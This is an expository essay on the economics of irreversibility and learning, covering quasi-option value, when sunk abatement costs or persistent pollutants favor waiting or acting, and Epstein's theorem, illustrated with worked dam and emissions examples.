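# Competing irreversibilities: when the prospect of learning favors acting sooner

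## What do irreversibility and learning mean in a decision under uncertainty?

People often have to make permanent decisions before they know the consequences. A government may flood a valley for a reservoir before biologists have finished listing the species there, and countries keep adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere while estimates of the eventual damage still differ widely. In both cases people will know more in twenty years than they do now. Economists began to study how that expectation should affect today's choice with Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and a paper that Claude Henry published the same year. Both papers concluded that the prospect of learning favors the choice that leaves more options open, a result now known as the irreversibility effect.

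The idea has since spread from nature conservation to climate policy, and it also bears on how fast to develop advanced artificial intelligence. It is harder to apply in both areas because holding back can also cause irreversible losses. A country that cuts emissions pays for equipment it may turn out not to need, and people die of diseases that a delayed technology might have cured. Whether the prospect of learning then favors holding back or going ahead depends on details that require some formal definitions to state.

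### Two choices with a signal in between

The simplest model has two periods. A decision-maker makes a first choice, $x_1$ (how much of a valley to develop, say). A signal then arrives that bears on which state of the world is true, and the decision-maker makes a second choice, $x_2$, from whatever options the first has left. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, write the problem as

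$$\max_{x_1}\Big\{B_1(x_1)+\sum_j q_j\max_{x_2\in C_2(x_1)}\sum_i \pi_{ij}\,B_2(x_1,x_2,z_i)\Big\}$$

Here $B_1$ is the known benefit in the first period, and $B_2$ is the benefit in the second, which depends on the true state $z_i$. Signal $j$ arrives with probability $q_j$, after which the decision-maker assigns probability $\pi_{ij}$ to state $i$. The second "max" is inside the sum over signals, so the decision-maker can choose a different $x_2$ after each signal. Without a signal, the decision-maker must choose one $x_2$ for all states.

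Irreversibility enters mainly through $C_2(x_1)$, the set of options that remain. People cannot undo an irreversible choice later, or can do so only at a cost, so it narrows or burdens their later choices. A dam narrows them because the flooded area next period cannot be smaller than it is now. A pollutant that accumulates mostly burdens them. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model a good whose early consumption adds to a harmful stock. People can still choose how much to consume later, but the more they consumed early, the more they must give up to keep their total exposure at a given level.

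Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, points out that if people could undo the first choice for free, they could leave the prospect of information out of the analysis, because nothing would link the two periods. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, shows that even when the periods are linked, learning can change today's best level of emissions only if today's emissions affect the *marginal* cost of later emissions, meaning the cost of one more unit. Today's emissions may add a great deal to total damage in the next period without changing that marginal cost.

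Learning means getting information about which state of the world is true before making the later decision. Unless stated otherwise, this information comes with time, whatever one does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and distinguish it from dependent learning, where the development itself produces the information. In their example of dependent learning, an oil company drills exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities. Learning about the medicinal properties of wild plants is independent, because biologists can study the plants without anybody clearing the habitat. If development is the only way to find out, the case for some development gets stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was often the more relevant assumption for decisions about conservation.

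### What counts as better information

Suppose the valley is either precious, because it holds something people will come to value highly, or ordinary, and the two are equally likely today. The results of a biological survey will arrive before the second decision. If such surveys are right 80 percent of the time, whether the valley is precious or ordinary, a favorable result raises the probability that it is precious from 50 to 80 percent, and an unfavorable result lowers it to 20 percent. The two results are equally likely, so the later probabilities average 50 percent. This average must equal today's probability, because anyone who expected the survey to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

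A cruder survey, right 60 percent of the time, moves the belief only to 60 or 40 percent, and a perfect one moves it to 100 or 0. Better information, in the sense the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951, spreads later beliefs more widely around the same starting beliefs. Gollier and colleagues imagine two economies that face the same risk, in which "only the experts differ".

Mäler uses an equivalent test as his definition. One signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their aims and options, expects to do at least as well with it. The two versions are linked because each option's expected payoff is a straight line in the probabilities. The payoff of the *best* option is therefore the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which bends upward, so spreading the beliefs raises the average payoff. Some pairs of signals can't be ranked. For example,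 a survey that never misses a rare species but raises false alarms is neither more nor less informative by this test than one that never raises a false alarm but misses many species.

### Damming the valley now or later

The payoffs in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars, net of building costs. A dam built in the first period earns 10 in that period and 50 in the second, which represents all the time after the first. A dam built in the second period earns only the 50. The wild valley yields nothing in the first period, and in the second it is worth 80 if it is precious and 0 if it is ordinary.

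If no survey is coming, building the dam now is worth 60. Waiting is worth only 50, because the wild valley has an expected value of 40 and the decision-maker would still build the dam later. It is therefore better to build now. If a perfect survey is coming, the decision-maker can wait, then keep the valley if it proves precious (80) or build if it proves ordinary (50). Waiting is then worth 65 on average, so it is better than building now for 60.

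| Accuracy of the survey | Later belief that the valley is precious | Value of waiting | Value of damming now | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 50% | 50 | 60 | Dam |
| 60% | 60% or 40% | 50 | 60 | Dam |
| 80% | 80% or 20% | 57 | 60 | Dam |
| 90% | 90% or 10% | 61 | 60 | Wait |
| 100% | 100% or 0% | 65 | 60 | Wait |

Information adds to the value of waiting only if it could change a later decision. The 60 percent survey therefore adds nothing. Even after good news, the wild valley has an expected value of 48, less than the 50 from the dam, so the decision-maker would build the dam whatever the result.

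Better information leaves the value of damming now unchanged, because whoever has flooded the valley cannot act on it, while the value of waiting either rises or stays the same. As Fisher and Hanemann (1989) show in *Option Value*, the average of the best payoffs in each state is never less than the best average payoff, so better information can shift the comparison only toward waiting. The argument does not require the decision-maker to dislike risk.

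This is the result of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry. Narain and colleagues state that it holds if the choice is all-or-nothing or the benefits are linear. Linear benefits lead to much the same kind of choice, because a decision-maker who gains a fixed amount from each hectare will want to develop either every hectare or none. Under these conditions, anyone who would preserve the valley with no information coming will also preserve it when information is coming, and some people who would have built the dam will wait. With nonlinear benefits and choices of degree, the result is no longer guaranteed. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning*, credit Larry Epstein with showing in 1980 that the original analysis rested on special cases, and with finding sufficient conditions for the effect and for its opposite.

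Quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting. With the perfect survey it is 15, the difference between 65 and 50. The OECD, in guidance on cost-benefit analysis, describes it as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment. The decision-maker in the example should dam at once for any first-period profit above zero if no survey is coming, but only for a profit above 15 if a perfect survey is coming.

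Irreversibility raises the hurdle for a project but does not rule it out. If the dam earned 20 in the first period instead of 10, damming now would be worth 70 and waiting 65, so the right decision would be to flood the valley for good, even though perfect information was coming. Fisher and Hanemann made this point in 1985, after the economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. They thought he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had already written that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and that one then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

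Quasi-option value also differs from the survey's value to a decision-maker who has not yet chosen what to do. The perfect survey raises the best attainable result from 60 to 65, so that decision-maker should pay at most 5 for it. The quasi-option value of 15 is what the survey is worth to someone who has already committed to leaving the valley alone for now.

*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) models the choice between preserving and developing Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the northwestern United States. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and that breeders might turn into a perennial crop. On their assumptions, developing the habitat had expected future benefits of $3.111 billion and preserving it only $0.763 billion, but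 the option value was still $0.328 billion. Development now would be worthwhile only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the research under way would develop the habitat if they were greater by any amount.

### More uncertainty and more learning

The effect of more uncertainty on today's choice is distinct from the effect of expecting to resolve a given uncertainty, as the valley example shows. Suppose first that everyone knows the wild valley is worth exactly 40. Damming now yields 60 and waiting yields 50. If the valley is instead equally likely to be worth 80 or 0, and no survey is coming, both figures stay the same for someone who cares only about expected value. Adding the perfect survey makes waiting the better choice. The change in the decision in this example therefore comes from the prospect of learning, but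 an analyst who went from the certain 40 to the uncertain valley with its survey in a single step might conclude that uncertainty favors conservation.

The two effects also interact, which helps explain the confusion. The same survey is more useful when the possible values are further apart. If the survey is still perfect but the possible values are narrowed to 60 and 20, with the mean still at 40, waiting is worth 55 and damming at once is again the better choice. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, examines the effect of spread by varying the amount of risk while leaving the opportunity to learn in place. He finds that investment is especially sensitive to risk if a firm cannot get its money back but can wait for news about prices and costs.

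Webster complains that much of the climate literature doesn't isolate the effect of learning. Some studies compare the best policy under certainty with the best policy under uncertainty that is later resolved, which mixes the effect of uncertainty with the effect of learning. Others estimate the value of getting the information earlier. Webster compares two cases that start with the same uncertainty, where all of it is resolved before the second decision in one case and none of it in the other. He defines the effect of learning as the difference between the best first choices in the two cases, and the term has that meaning from here on.

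Uncertainty and learning can have opposite effects on the best decision. *The trade-off between short- and long-lived greenhouse gases under uncertainty and learning* describes a numerical model of carbon dioxide and methane emissions in which news about the severity of climate change arrives in 2010 or 2020. In the model, uncertainty made it optimal to cut both gases more than under certainty, by enough to lower the expected temperature in 2200 by 0.08 °C, while learning made it optimal to cut both less.

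### Acting, waiting and precaution

Waiting to learn more can have opposite effects on the environment. In the valley, waiting means leaving nature alone. In the climate debate, it means setting weaker limits on emissions until the science is clearer, which allows more warming. Webster calls this "wait to learn" argument the most common one about learning. "Acting" is ambiguous too, since it can mean working against a harm, as in cutting emissions, or doing something that may cause one, such as building a dam or a new technology.

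"Precaution" here means limiting the possible permanent harm now, by cutting emissions in the case of climate and by holding back development or deployment in the case of AI. Gollier and colleagues use the idea in much this way when they ask whether the prospect of better science should lead a society to do more to prevent harm today. They had in mind the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

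Precaution is different from keeping options open, although leaving the valley wild is an example of both. A country that invests heavily in pollution control and then learns that the pollution does little damage cannot get its money back, so precaution can also be irreversible.

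## Which way does learning push when acting and waiting are both irreversible?

In the valley, only the dam was irreversible, so better information could shift the choice only toward waiting. With pollution, both choices are hard to reverse, because control equipment is hard to resell and gases emitted in the meantime may stay in the air for centuries. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls the money spent on pollution control a sunk cost, and the lasting harm prevented by adopting a policy now instead of later a "sunk benefit". The sunk cost is a reason to wait, while the sunk benefit is a reason to act now. A two-period example shows how learning affects the choice between acting and waiting.

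### Cutting emissions now or later

The numbers in this example are invented, in billions of dollars. A country can abate, meaning buy equipment that cuts its emissions, in the first period, in the second, or never. The pollutant's damage is high with probability $p$ and otherwise zero. The equipment costs $c$ in either period. A share $s$ of that cost is sunk, and the country gets the rest back by selling the equipment if damage proves to be zero. If damage is high, having the equipment in the second period saves $B$, which is more than $c$. Having it in the first period as well saves a further $D$, the harm from first-period emissions that nobody can remove afterwards. There is no discounting.

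Suppose the country finds out between the two periods whether damage is high. If it has already abated, it gains $B+D-c$ when damage is high and loses $sc$ when damage is zero. If it has waited, it buys the equipment only when damage is high, and gains $B-c$. The expected values are

$$\text{abate now: } p(B+D-c)-(1-p)sc \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } p(B-c)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. The country should abate now if

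$$pD>(1-p)sc$$

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss on equipment that turns out to be useless. The equipment's second-period benefit, $B$, drops out because a country that learns in time will have the equipment in place by then whether it bought at the start or waited.

If none of the cost is sunk ($s=0$), the right side is zero, so the country should abate now whenever first-period emissions could do any harm, and learning never favors waiting. If first-period emissions do no lasting harm ($D=0$), learning never favors acting now.

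Between these extremes, learning can push either way, as we can see by comparing the best first choice with and without news. Without news, a country that buys the equipment doesn't find out in time whether the equipment is needed, so it keeps it and bears the whole cost. Abating now is then worth $p(B+D)-c$, abating later is worth $pB-c$, and never abating is worth zero. The table gives two cases, both with $p=1/2$ and $c=10$.

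| | All of the cost sunk, $B=24$, $D=6$ | Half of the cost sunk, $B=11$, $D=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| No news coming: abate now | 5 | −0.5 |
| No news coming: abate later | 2 | −4.5 |
| No news coming: never abate | 0 | 0 |
| Best first choice without learning | Abate | Don't abate |
| Full news coming: abate now | 5 | 2 |
| Full news coming: wait and see | 7 | 0.5 |
| Best first choice with learning | Wait | Abate |

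When all of the cost is sunk, learning favors waiting. A country that has already bought the equipment can't sell it, so the news is useless to that country. For a country that has waited, the news half of the time prevents it from spending 10 for nothing, which raises the value of waiting from 2 to 7.

When half of the cost is sunk, the equipment is not worth buying without news, because it costs 10 and saves 9.5 on average. Buying it now and selling it later regardless would be worse, at −1. If news is coming, the country can buy the equipment, stop the first period's harm, and sell the equipment for 5 if damage proves to be zero. This possibility adds 2.5 to the value of abating now. Learning therefore favors acting in this case, since news adds only 0.5 to the value of waiting, because late abatement saves barely more than it costs.

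So learning favors whichever first choice the news improves more. For abating now, the improvement is the expected money from resale, $(1-p)(1-s)c$. $D$ affects neither improvement, because first-period emissions do the same harm whatever the country learns later. But $D$ does affect how much harm waiting does, and therefore whether learning changes the decision. In this example, learning favors early abatement only because the country can partly undo it.

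If the cost is entirely sunk, learning can never favor abating now. Suppose that $s=1$ and that a country expecting news would still abate now. Then $pD>(1-p)c$. Since $B>c$, we also have $pB>pc$. Adding the two gives $p(B+D)>c$, so the country would have abated now even if it expected no news. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that $B$ is the same whatever the country emitted in the first period. If early emissions made later ones more harmful, they would also affect the second decision, and learning could favor early cuts for that reason too.

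### Gases that last and equipment that lasts

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, treats the problem more generally. People who are learning about a pollutant as it accumulates may want to emit less than they otherwise would, in case the harm proves large and lasting. They may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. They can't do both, since less control means more emissions. Kolstad also separates this problem from risk aversion, which can change today's emissions even when nothing is irreversible.

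Anthony Fisher, who wrote the 1974 paper with Arrow, believed that Kolstad was the first to analyze the two irreversibilities together. According to Fisher's summary in *Reflections on Irreversibility* (2000), either one can affect first-period emissions if people will learn a significant amount. Which one dominates depends on how fast the pollutant decays relative to the equipment, and on how much damage people expect. For example, if the equipment lasts twenty years and the pollutant lasts two hundred, a country that buys too much equipment is stuck with the excess for much less time than a country that emits too much.

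Kolstad had found something similar in an earlier three-period model, which Pindyck describes. In that model, the pollutant never decays, and some of the uncertainty about the benefits of reducing it disappears between the first and second periods. If pollution control involves no sunk cost, faster learning lowers first-period emissions. If the cost is at least partly sunk, the effect could go either way. Likewise, in the two-period example above, the direction of the effect is definite at $s=0$ but not at $s=0.5$.

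Comparing decay with wear treats "sunk" as another word for "durable", and some economists object to that. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, argue that policymakers worry about being unable to turn equipment back into something useful. Equipment can last for decades and still be easy to sell or convert, so Narain and Fisher call capital sunk if converting it is prohibitively expensive, which is also what $s$ measures in the example. According to Fisher, the choice of definition does not affect the results of his two-period model with Narain, but it does matter in their long-run model.

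Sunk capital also constrains people more readily than past emissions do. It constrains them as soon as they want to sell equipment, whereas past emissions do so only if they would like to emit less than zero to make up for them. A country can usually compensate for too much carbon dioxide in the air by cutting a bit more later. The case where people would want negative emissions is central to Ulph and Ulph's analysis, but it never arose in Kolstad's numerical climate model.

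### Which of the two effects is larger?

Fisher and Urvashi Narain tried to measure the two effects and reached opposite rankings five years apart. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, reported that, loosely speaking, the accumulation of gases had the stronger effect. Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, found that sunk capital had the stronger effect. Their 2002 working paper of the same title called the capital effect "much stronger", but the published abstract omits "much".

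The models behind these rankings differ, including in how they treat learning. The 1998 theory covers an unlimited number of periods. In each one, people divide a fixed output between consumption, which causes emissions, and equipment that reduces them. A catastrophe may strike at any time and would reduce everyone's well-being to zero forever. Nobody could act on news of the catastrophe, so waiting for that news has no benefit. Only the accompanying simulations include learning. The next version, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999), omits learning because adding it to a model that already tracks both equipment and gases would have made the equations intractable.

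By 2000 the theory had shown that in the steady state, where the economy eventually settles, making capital more sunk has no effect on investment, whereas making the pollutant more persistent raises it. In that state people invest just enough to replace equipment as it wears out. They don't want to sell any of it, so it doesn't matter that they can't. This result helps to explain why the persistence of greenhouse gases had a stronger effect than sunk capital. But Narain and Fisher thought that for these gases the steady state was probably of less concern than how soon and how stringently to cut emissions.

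The long-run result is also less general than it may look. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, a 1999 paper, finds that even in the long run, a firm that can't reverse its investments may have either more capital or less than one that can. Being stuck with capital it would like to sell tends to raise the firm's capital stock, but another effect tends to lower it.

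The later model has only two periods, and people in it can act on what they learn. As Fisher describes it, they know by the start of the second period whether a climate event has happened, such as a 5°F rise in the average global temperature, and whether the damage is high or low. If the damage is low, they would like to turn some of their equipment back into consumption, but they get less for it the more sunk it is. First-period investment therefore falls as capital becomes more sunk, and it rises as gases become more persistent. The theory establishes only these directions, and the ranking comes from the numerical version.

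The ability to act on news can't fully explain the reversal, since the 1998 simulations also included some learning. The meaning of "reversible" gases changed too. In the 1998 model, equipment could remove gases from the air as well as reduce new emissions, so making the gases irreversible meant losing both that removal and natural decay, which is a large change. From 1999, equipment could only reduce new emissions, and irreversibility meant only that gases decayed slowly. But Fisher still gave priority to the irreversibility of gases in May 2000, when he presented the two-period theory, so the reversal seems to have come with the later numerical work.

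The 2003 ranking is more relevant to decisions made before the facts are in, because sunk equipment matters most to people who may soon wish they hadn't bought it. However, this ranking of sizes comes from one numerical model and depends on the numbers put into it. Fisher and Narain also hold learning fixed while they vary how sunk the capital is and how fast the gases decay. They therefore measure the effect of irreversibility when people will learn, but not how learning itself affects irreversible choices.

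In their model, the climate event also becomes more likely as the stock of gases grows, which gives people another reason to invest early if they expect the event to leave them worse off. Fisher reports that this makes the theoretical effect of sunk capital ambiguous. People hesitate to buy equipment that they can't sell, but that equipment also lowers the chance of the event that would make them need it.

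### How bad should damage be before a government acts?

In practice a government can adopt a policy at any time. In a model published in its final form in 2000, Pindyck asks how high damage must be before it should. Let $\theta$ be the yearly damage from each ton of pollutant in the air. The government knows $\theta$ today, but its future path is random, with an expected growth rate, or drift, of $\alpha$ and a volatility of $\sigma$. A volatility of 20 percent means that $\theta$ typically moves up or down by about a fifth in a year. The pollutant decays at the rate $\delta$, and the discount rate is $r$. The policy permanently ends all emissions at a sunk cost of $k$ per ton of yearly emissions.

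One ton of emissions every year, forever, causes damage with an expected present value of $\theta/[(r-\alpha)(r+\delta-\alpha)]$, if each ton emitted adds a ton to the stock. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the policy once this exceeds $k$, or in other words once $\theta$ exceeds $k(r-\alpha)(r+\delta-\alpha)$. If the government can wait and watch $\theta$, the threshold is higher:

$$\theta^*=\frac{g}{g-1}\;k\,(r-\alpha)(r+\delta-\alpha)$$

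The number $g$ is the positive solution of $\tfrac12\sigma^2 g(g-1)+\alpha g-r=0$ and is always greater than 1. With no drift it equals $\tfrac12+\sqrt{\tfrac14+2r/\sigma^2}$, so as volatility rises, $g$ falls toward 1 and the factor $g/(g-1)$ grows.

The factor arises because a government that adopts the policy gives up the option of adopting it later. Let $V$ be the present value of the damage that the policy would prevent, per ton of yearly emissions. The option is worth $A\theta^g$, where $A$ is a constant. At the best moment to adopt, the option is worth as much as adopting, so $A\theta^g=V-k$. The two values must also be rising at the same rate, since otherwise the government could do better by moving slightly earlier or later, and this gives $gA\theta^g=V$. Together, the two conditions give $V/g=V-k$, so $V=k\,g/(g-1)$. The prevented damage must be at least $g/(g-1)$ times the cost,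 whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis it only has to equal the cost.

In Pindyck's numerical example, a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The discount rate is 4 percent, the pollutant decays by 2 percent a year, and damage per ton has no drift. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the policy if damage exceeded $16 a ton. Damage is currently $20 a ton, so the policy would prevent $2.5 billion of damage, for a net value of $0.5 billion. But if damage per ton has 20 percent volatility, the option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the value of adopting it now, so the government should wait.

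| Volatility of damage | Factor $g/(g-1)$ | Damage per ton at which to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $16 |
| 10% | 1.4 | $23 |
| 20% | 2 | $32 |
| 40% | 3.7 | $60 |

A volatility of just over 6 percent is enough to raise the threshold above the current $20. When volatility is around 20 percent, ten more points of it raise the threshold about as much as one more point on the discount rate. Pindyck argues that volatility deserves more attention than it gets, because economists disagree about the discount rate only within a narrow range, while most cost-benefit studies implicitly set volatility to zero.

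The pollutant's persistence enters the formula through $\delta$, which appears in the ordinary threshold but not in $g$. Slower decay makes each ton more harmful over time, which lowers the threshold. If the pollutant decayed by 1 percent a year instead of 2, the government should act at $27 instead of $32, and if it never decayed, at $21. But each figure is still twice the ordinary threshold for that pollutant. Persistence makes early action more attractive without changing the factor by which the chance to wait for news raises the threshold, much as $D$ adds to the cost of waiting in the two-period example. Pindyck finds the same factor when damage rises with the square of the stock, although a larger stock then lowers the threshold.

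Pindyck also lets the government choose how far to cut. In one version it can cut only once, and the cost per ton rises with the size of the cut. Without volatility, a very small cut becomes worthwhile when damage reaches $12 a ton. With a volatility of 4.5 percent, the government should wait until damage reaches $17 a ton and then make a much deeper cut, from 300,000 to about 111,000 tons a year. In another version the government can tighten its limit at any time but never relax it, and the same factor applies to each additional ton. Pindyck simulated this version with damage drifting upward by 1 percent a year. Without volatility, the government began by cutting emissions to about 70,000 tons. The more volatility he added, the higher average emissions were, both at the start and after 20 years.

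Higher volatility, however, both widens the range of possible future damage and brings more news each year. Pindyck doesn't consider a case with the same uncertainty without the news, but we can work one out from his example. Without drift, expected damage stays at $20 a ton in every future year. Because that is more than $16, a government that had to fix the adoption date today would adopt the policy at once, whatever the volatility. At 20 percent volatility, the whole gap between $16 and $32 is therefore an effect of learning. The gap between the thresholds at 10 and 20 percent can't be attributed to learning alone, because the uncertainty also differs.

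Learning also cannot favor earlier action in this model, because the full cost is sunk and the government can never undo the policy. Once the government has adopted the policy, news is of no use to it, just as news was of no use to the country that couldn't sell its equipment. Pindyck notes that making the cost only partly sunk would be easy in the version with gradual cuts. His factor of 2 is best read as the answer for a policy that nobody can reverse. The threshold for adopting a carbon tax would be lower if a later government could repeal it after firms had spent only part of the money.

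In the two-period example, the news resolves the uncertainty permanently. In this model $\theta$ keeps changing, so the government knows the current damage but is always uncertain about future damage. Pindyck thought this was realistic for global warming, acid rain and species extinction, where he saw little evidence that the uncertainty would ever go away.

### When the size of the stock is uncertain

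In Pindyck's main model, the government knows how much pollutant is in the air but not how much harm each ton will do in future. In Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the planner knows how much harm any given stock of pollutant does, but the stock fluctuates because the physical and chemical processes that remove the pollutant are partly random. Harm rises faster than the stock, for instance with its square. The planner can pay a sunk cost once to reduce emissions permanently and must choose the stock level at which to do so.

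Small fluctuations can move the decision either way. When reducing emissions is cheap compared with the harm, the planner would act at a low stock anyway, and small fluctuations lower the critical stock further. As the cost rises, the risk of wasting the money matters more, and small fluctuations can raise the critical stock. If the fluctuations are large enough, the planner should always cut emissions immediately.

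This result differs from Pindyck's, in which more volatility always means a longer wait. The difference comes from how harm rises with the stock. Suppose harm equals the square of the stock. A stock of 100 then does harm of 10,000. A stock equally likely to be 50 or 150 has the same average, but its expected harm is 12,500. As the fluctuations widen, expected harm increases without limit while the cost of cutting emissions stays the same, so at some point cutting at once becomes worthwhile. Pindyck agrees that how harm varies with the stock is essential. If harm were proportional to the stock, random changes in the stock would not affect the best policy.

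Saphores and Carr's result is therefore about uncertainty, and it doesn't show that learning favors early cuts. Expected harm would be 12,500 even if the planner were never going to measure the stock again. Since the planner can make only one cut and can't reverse it, new information is useful only before the cut. Learning by itself still favors waiting in their model, but when the fluctuations are large, the increase in expected harm outweighs the benefit of waiting to learn.

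Their paper is still a reason not to treat Pindyck's factor as a general rule for pollution. A government may be unsure about both the value of the damage and the behavior of the stock, and the two kinds of uncertainty can call for opposite policies.

### Polluting equipment is also sunk

All these models treat equipment that reduces emissions as sunk but leave out the equipment that causes them. A coal-fired power station is also hard to convert to another use. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019) ask when investors should stop building such plants if climate policy is going to make them less profitable.

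Baldwin and colleagues begin with a household that owns an asset whose return will eventually fall below the return on other investments. If the household could convert the asset into something else, it could keep investing until the return fell and then move its money. If it can't, it has to consider the poor years ahead each time it invests, so it should stop sooner. For the same reason, a country that can't convert its coal plants should stop building them earlier than if it could, which lowers emissions in the short term. Baldwin and colleagues derive a minimum for how much earlier, which is longer for longer-lived assets.

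Once construction stops, the existing plants earn more than other investments for a while, which makes up for the losses that come later. Eventually part of the capacity stands idle and the return falls to zero. An investor may therefore have good reason to build a plant even while expecting to abandon it before it wears out.

To quantify this, Baldwin and colleagues extend DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, with separate clean and polluting energy sectors. Investment in coal-fired plants has to end very soon if warming must stay below 2°C, but the effect disappears if the target is mild enough. They cite an estimate that investors were planning to spend almost $1 trillion on new coal plants.

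Their mechanism also works against the "green paradox", the idea that fossil fuel owners who expect a rising carbon tax will extract and sell more now. Power station owners who expect the same tax have a reason to build fewer plants and so burn less fuel.

Baldwin and colleagues call their result an "irreversibility effect", but they use the term differently from Arrow and Fisher's successors. Everyone in the Baldwin model knows that returns will fall, and nobody is waiting for new information. The effect strengthens the case for early policy because it raises the cost of waiting.

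The two-period example can include such a cost. Take the case in which all the cost of abatement is sunk, and waiting is worth 7 while abating now is worth 5. Suppose a country that waits also builds a coal plant in the first period, and has to write off 5 of the plant's value if damage turns out to be high and it switches to clean equipment. Waiting is then worth only 4.5, so the country should abate now even though it will soon know exactly how harmful the pollutant is. In the rule, the write-off is added to $D$, and with these numbers any write-off above 4 changes the decision.

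## What must be true for better information to favor more precaution now?

The examples so far mostly involved all-or-nothing choices. Many real choices are matters of degree, such as how many tons to emit or how many hectares to clear. For these, it is harder to see which first choice benefits most from later information. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) provides a test that economists still use. The test often gives no answer for pollution, and economists disagree about how much that matters.

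### Epstein's theorem

Write $x$ for the first choice, such as this decade's emissions, and $\pi$ for the decision-maker's beliefs after the signal, which are a list of probabilities for the possible states. The best expected payoff in the second period is then

$$J(x,\pi)=\max_{x_2\in C_2(x)}\sum_i \pi_i\,B_2(x,x_2,z_i)$$

The slope $J_x$ is the change in that payoff from one more unit of $x$. For emissions it is negative, because a ton emitted now makes the future worse.

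The theorem's conclusion depends on how this slope changes with beliefs. Better information lowers the best $x$ or leaves it unchanged if $J_x$ is concave in $\pi$ (bends downward), and raises it or leaves it unchanged if $J_x$ is convex (bends upward).

The proof is short. Let $x^*$ be the best first choice with the better signal, which brings message $j$ with probability $q_j$ and leads to beliefs $\pi_j$. At $x^*$ a small change gains nothing, so

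$$B_1'(x^*)+\sum_j q_j\,J_x(x^*,\pi_j)=0$$

Now replace the signal with a poorer one, which brings message $k$ with probability $q'_k$ and leads to beliefs $\pi'_k$. These beliefs have the same average as before but vary less. The average of a concave function rises when its inputs vary less, so if $J_x$ is concave,

$$B_1'(x^*)+\sum_k q'_k\,J_x(x^*,\pi'_k)\ge 0$$

With the poorer signal, the expected payoff is therefore still rising or level at $x^*$. Epstein assumes that this payoff has a single peak, so the peak must be at or above $x^*$. The best choice with the better signal is thus no higher than with the poorer one. If $J_x$ is convex, the same steps give the opposite result.

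To interpret the condition, let the value of information, $V(x)$, be the amount by which the better signal raises the expected payoff from the first choice $x$. This value rises with $x$ if $J_x$ is convex and falls if $J_x$ is concave. Learning therefore shifts the first choice in the direction that raises $V$, just as in the earlier abatement example it favored the choice whose payoff the news improved more.

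Learning favors lower emissions now if the information is always worth more to a country that has emitted less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, give a similar condition, that the irreversibility effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information* provides a general condition that unifies many of the separate ones in environmental economics. It also covers cases where the decision-maker's own actions produce the information.

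If $J_x$ bends upward for some beliefs and downward for others, the theorem does not apply. Epstein adds that there are then always starting prospects and two poorer signals for which one signal leads to a higher first choice than the better signal does, and the other to a lower one. So knowing only that science will improve is not enough to tell which way today's choice should move.

### Where irreversibility comes in

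The theorem has no condition about irreversibility. The limit that the first choice places on the second, $C_2(x)$, appears only inside $J$, and it matters only if it affects the curvature of $J_x$.

Epstein's example of highways and farms shows how it can do so. A planner decides how much farmland, $x$, to leave unpaved. More farms can become highways later, but no highway can become a farm again. Suppose the news makes the planner want to pave more. An extra hectare of farmland kept in the first period would only have been paved in the second, so it adds nothing. If the news instead makes the planner wish for more farmland than is left, an extra hectare adds its expected net benefit as a farm. Together these give

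$$J_x=\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_i \pi_i\,v'(x,z_i)\Big\}$$

where $v'(x,z_i)$ is the net benefit of one more hectare of farmland in state $z_i$. As a function of beliefs, this is a flat stretch joined to a rising one, so it bends upward. Better information therefore leads the planner to keep more farmland.

The bending happens only at the join, so only some kinds of news matter. Suppose a poorer survey merges two messages into one. This doesn't affect the first decision if the planner would have paved more land after either message, or would have regretted the lost farmland after either. The planner paves more at the start only if the poorer survey merges news that calls for more paving with news that causes regret.

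### Capital first, labor later

In another of Epstein's examples, the prospect of learning changes a firm's first decision even though that decision does not limit its later options. The firm must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product. After it receives news about the price, it can hire as many workers as it likes, but it cannot buy or sell machines. Whether this prospect leads it to buy more machines depends on how easily workers can replace them.

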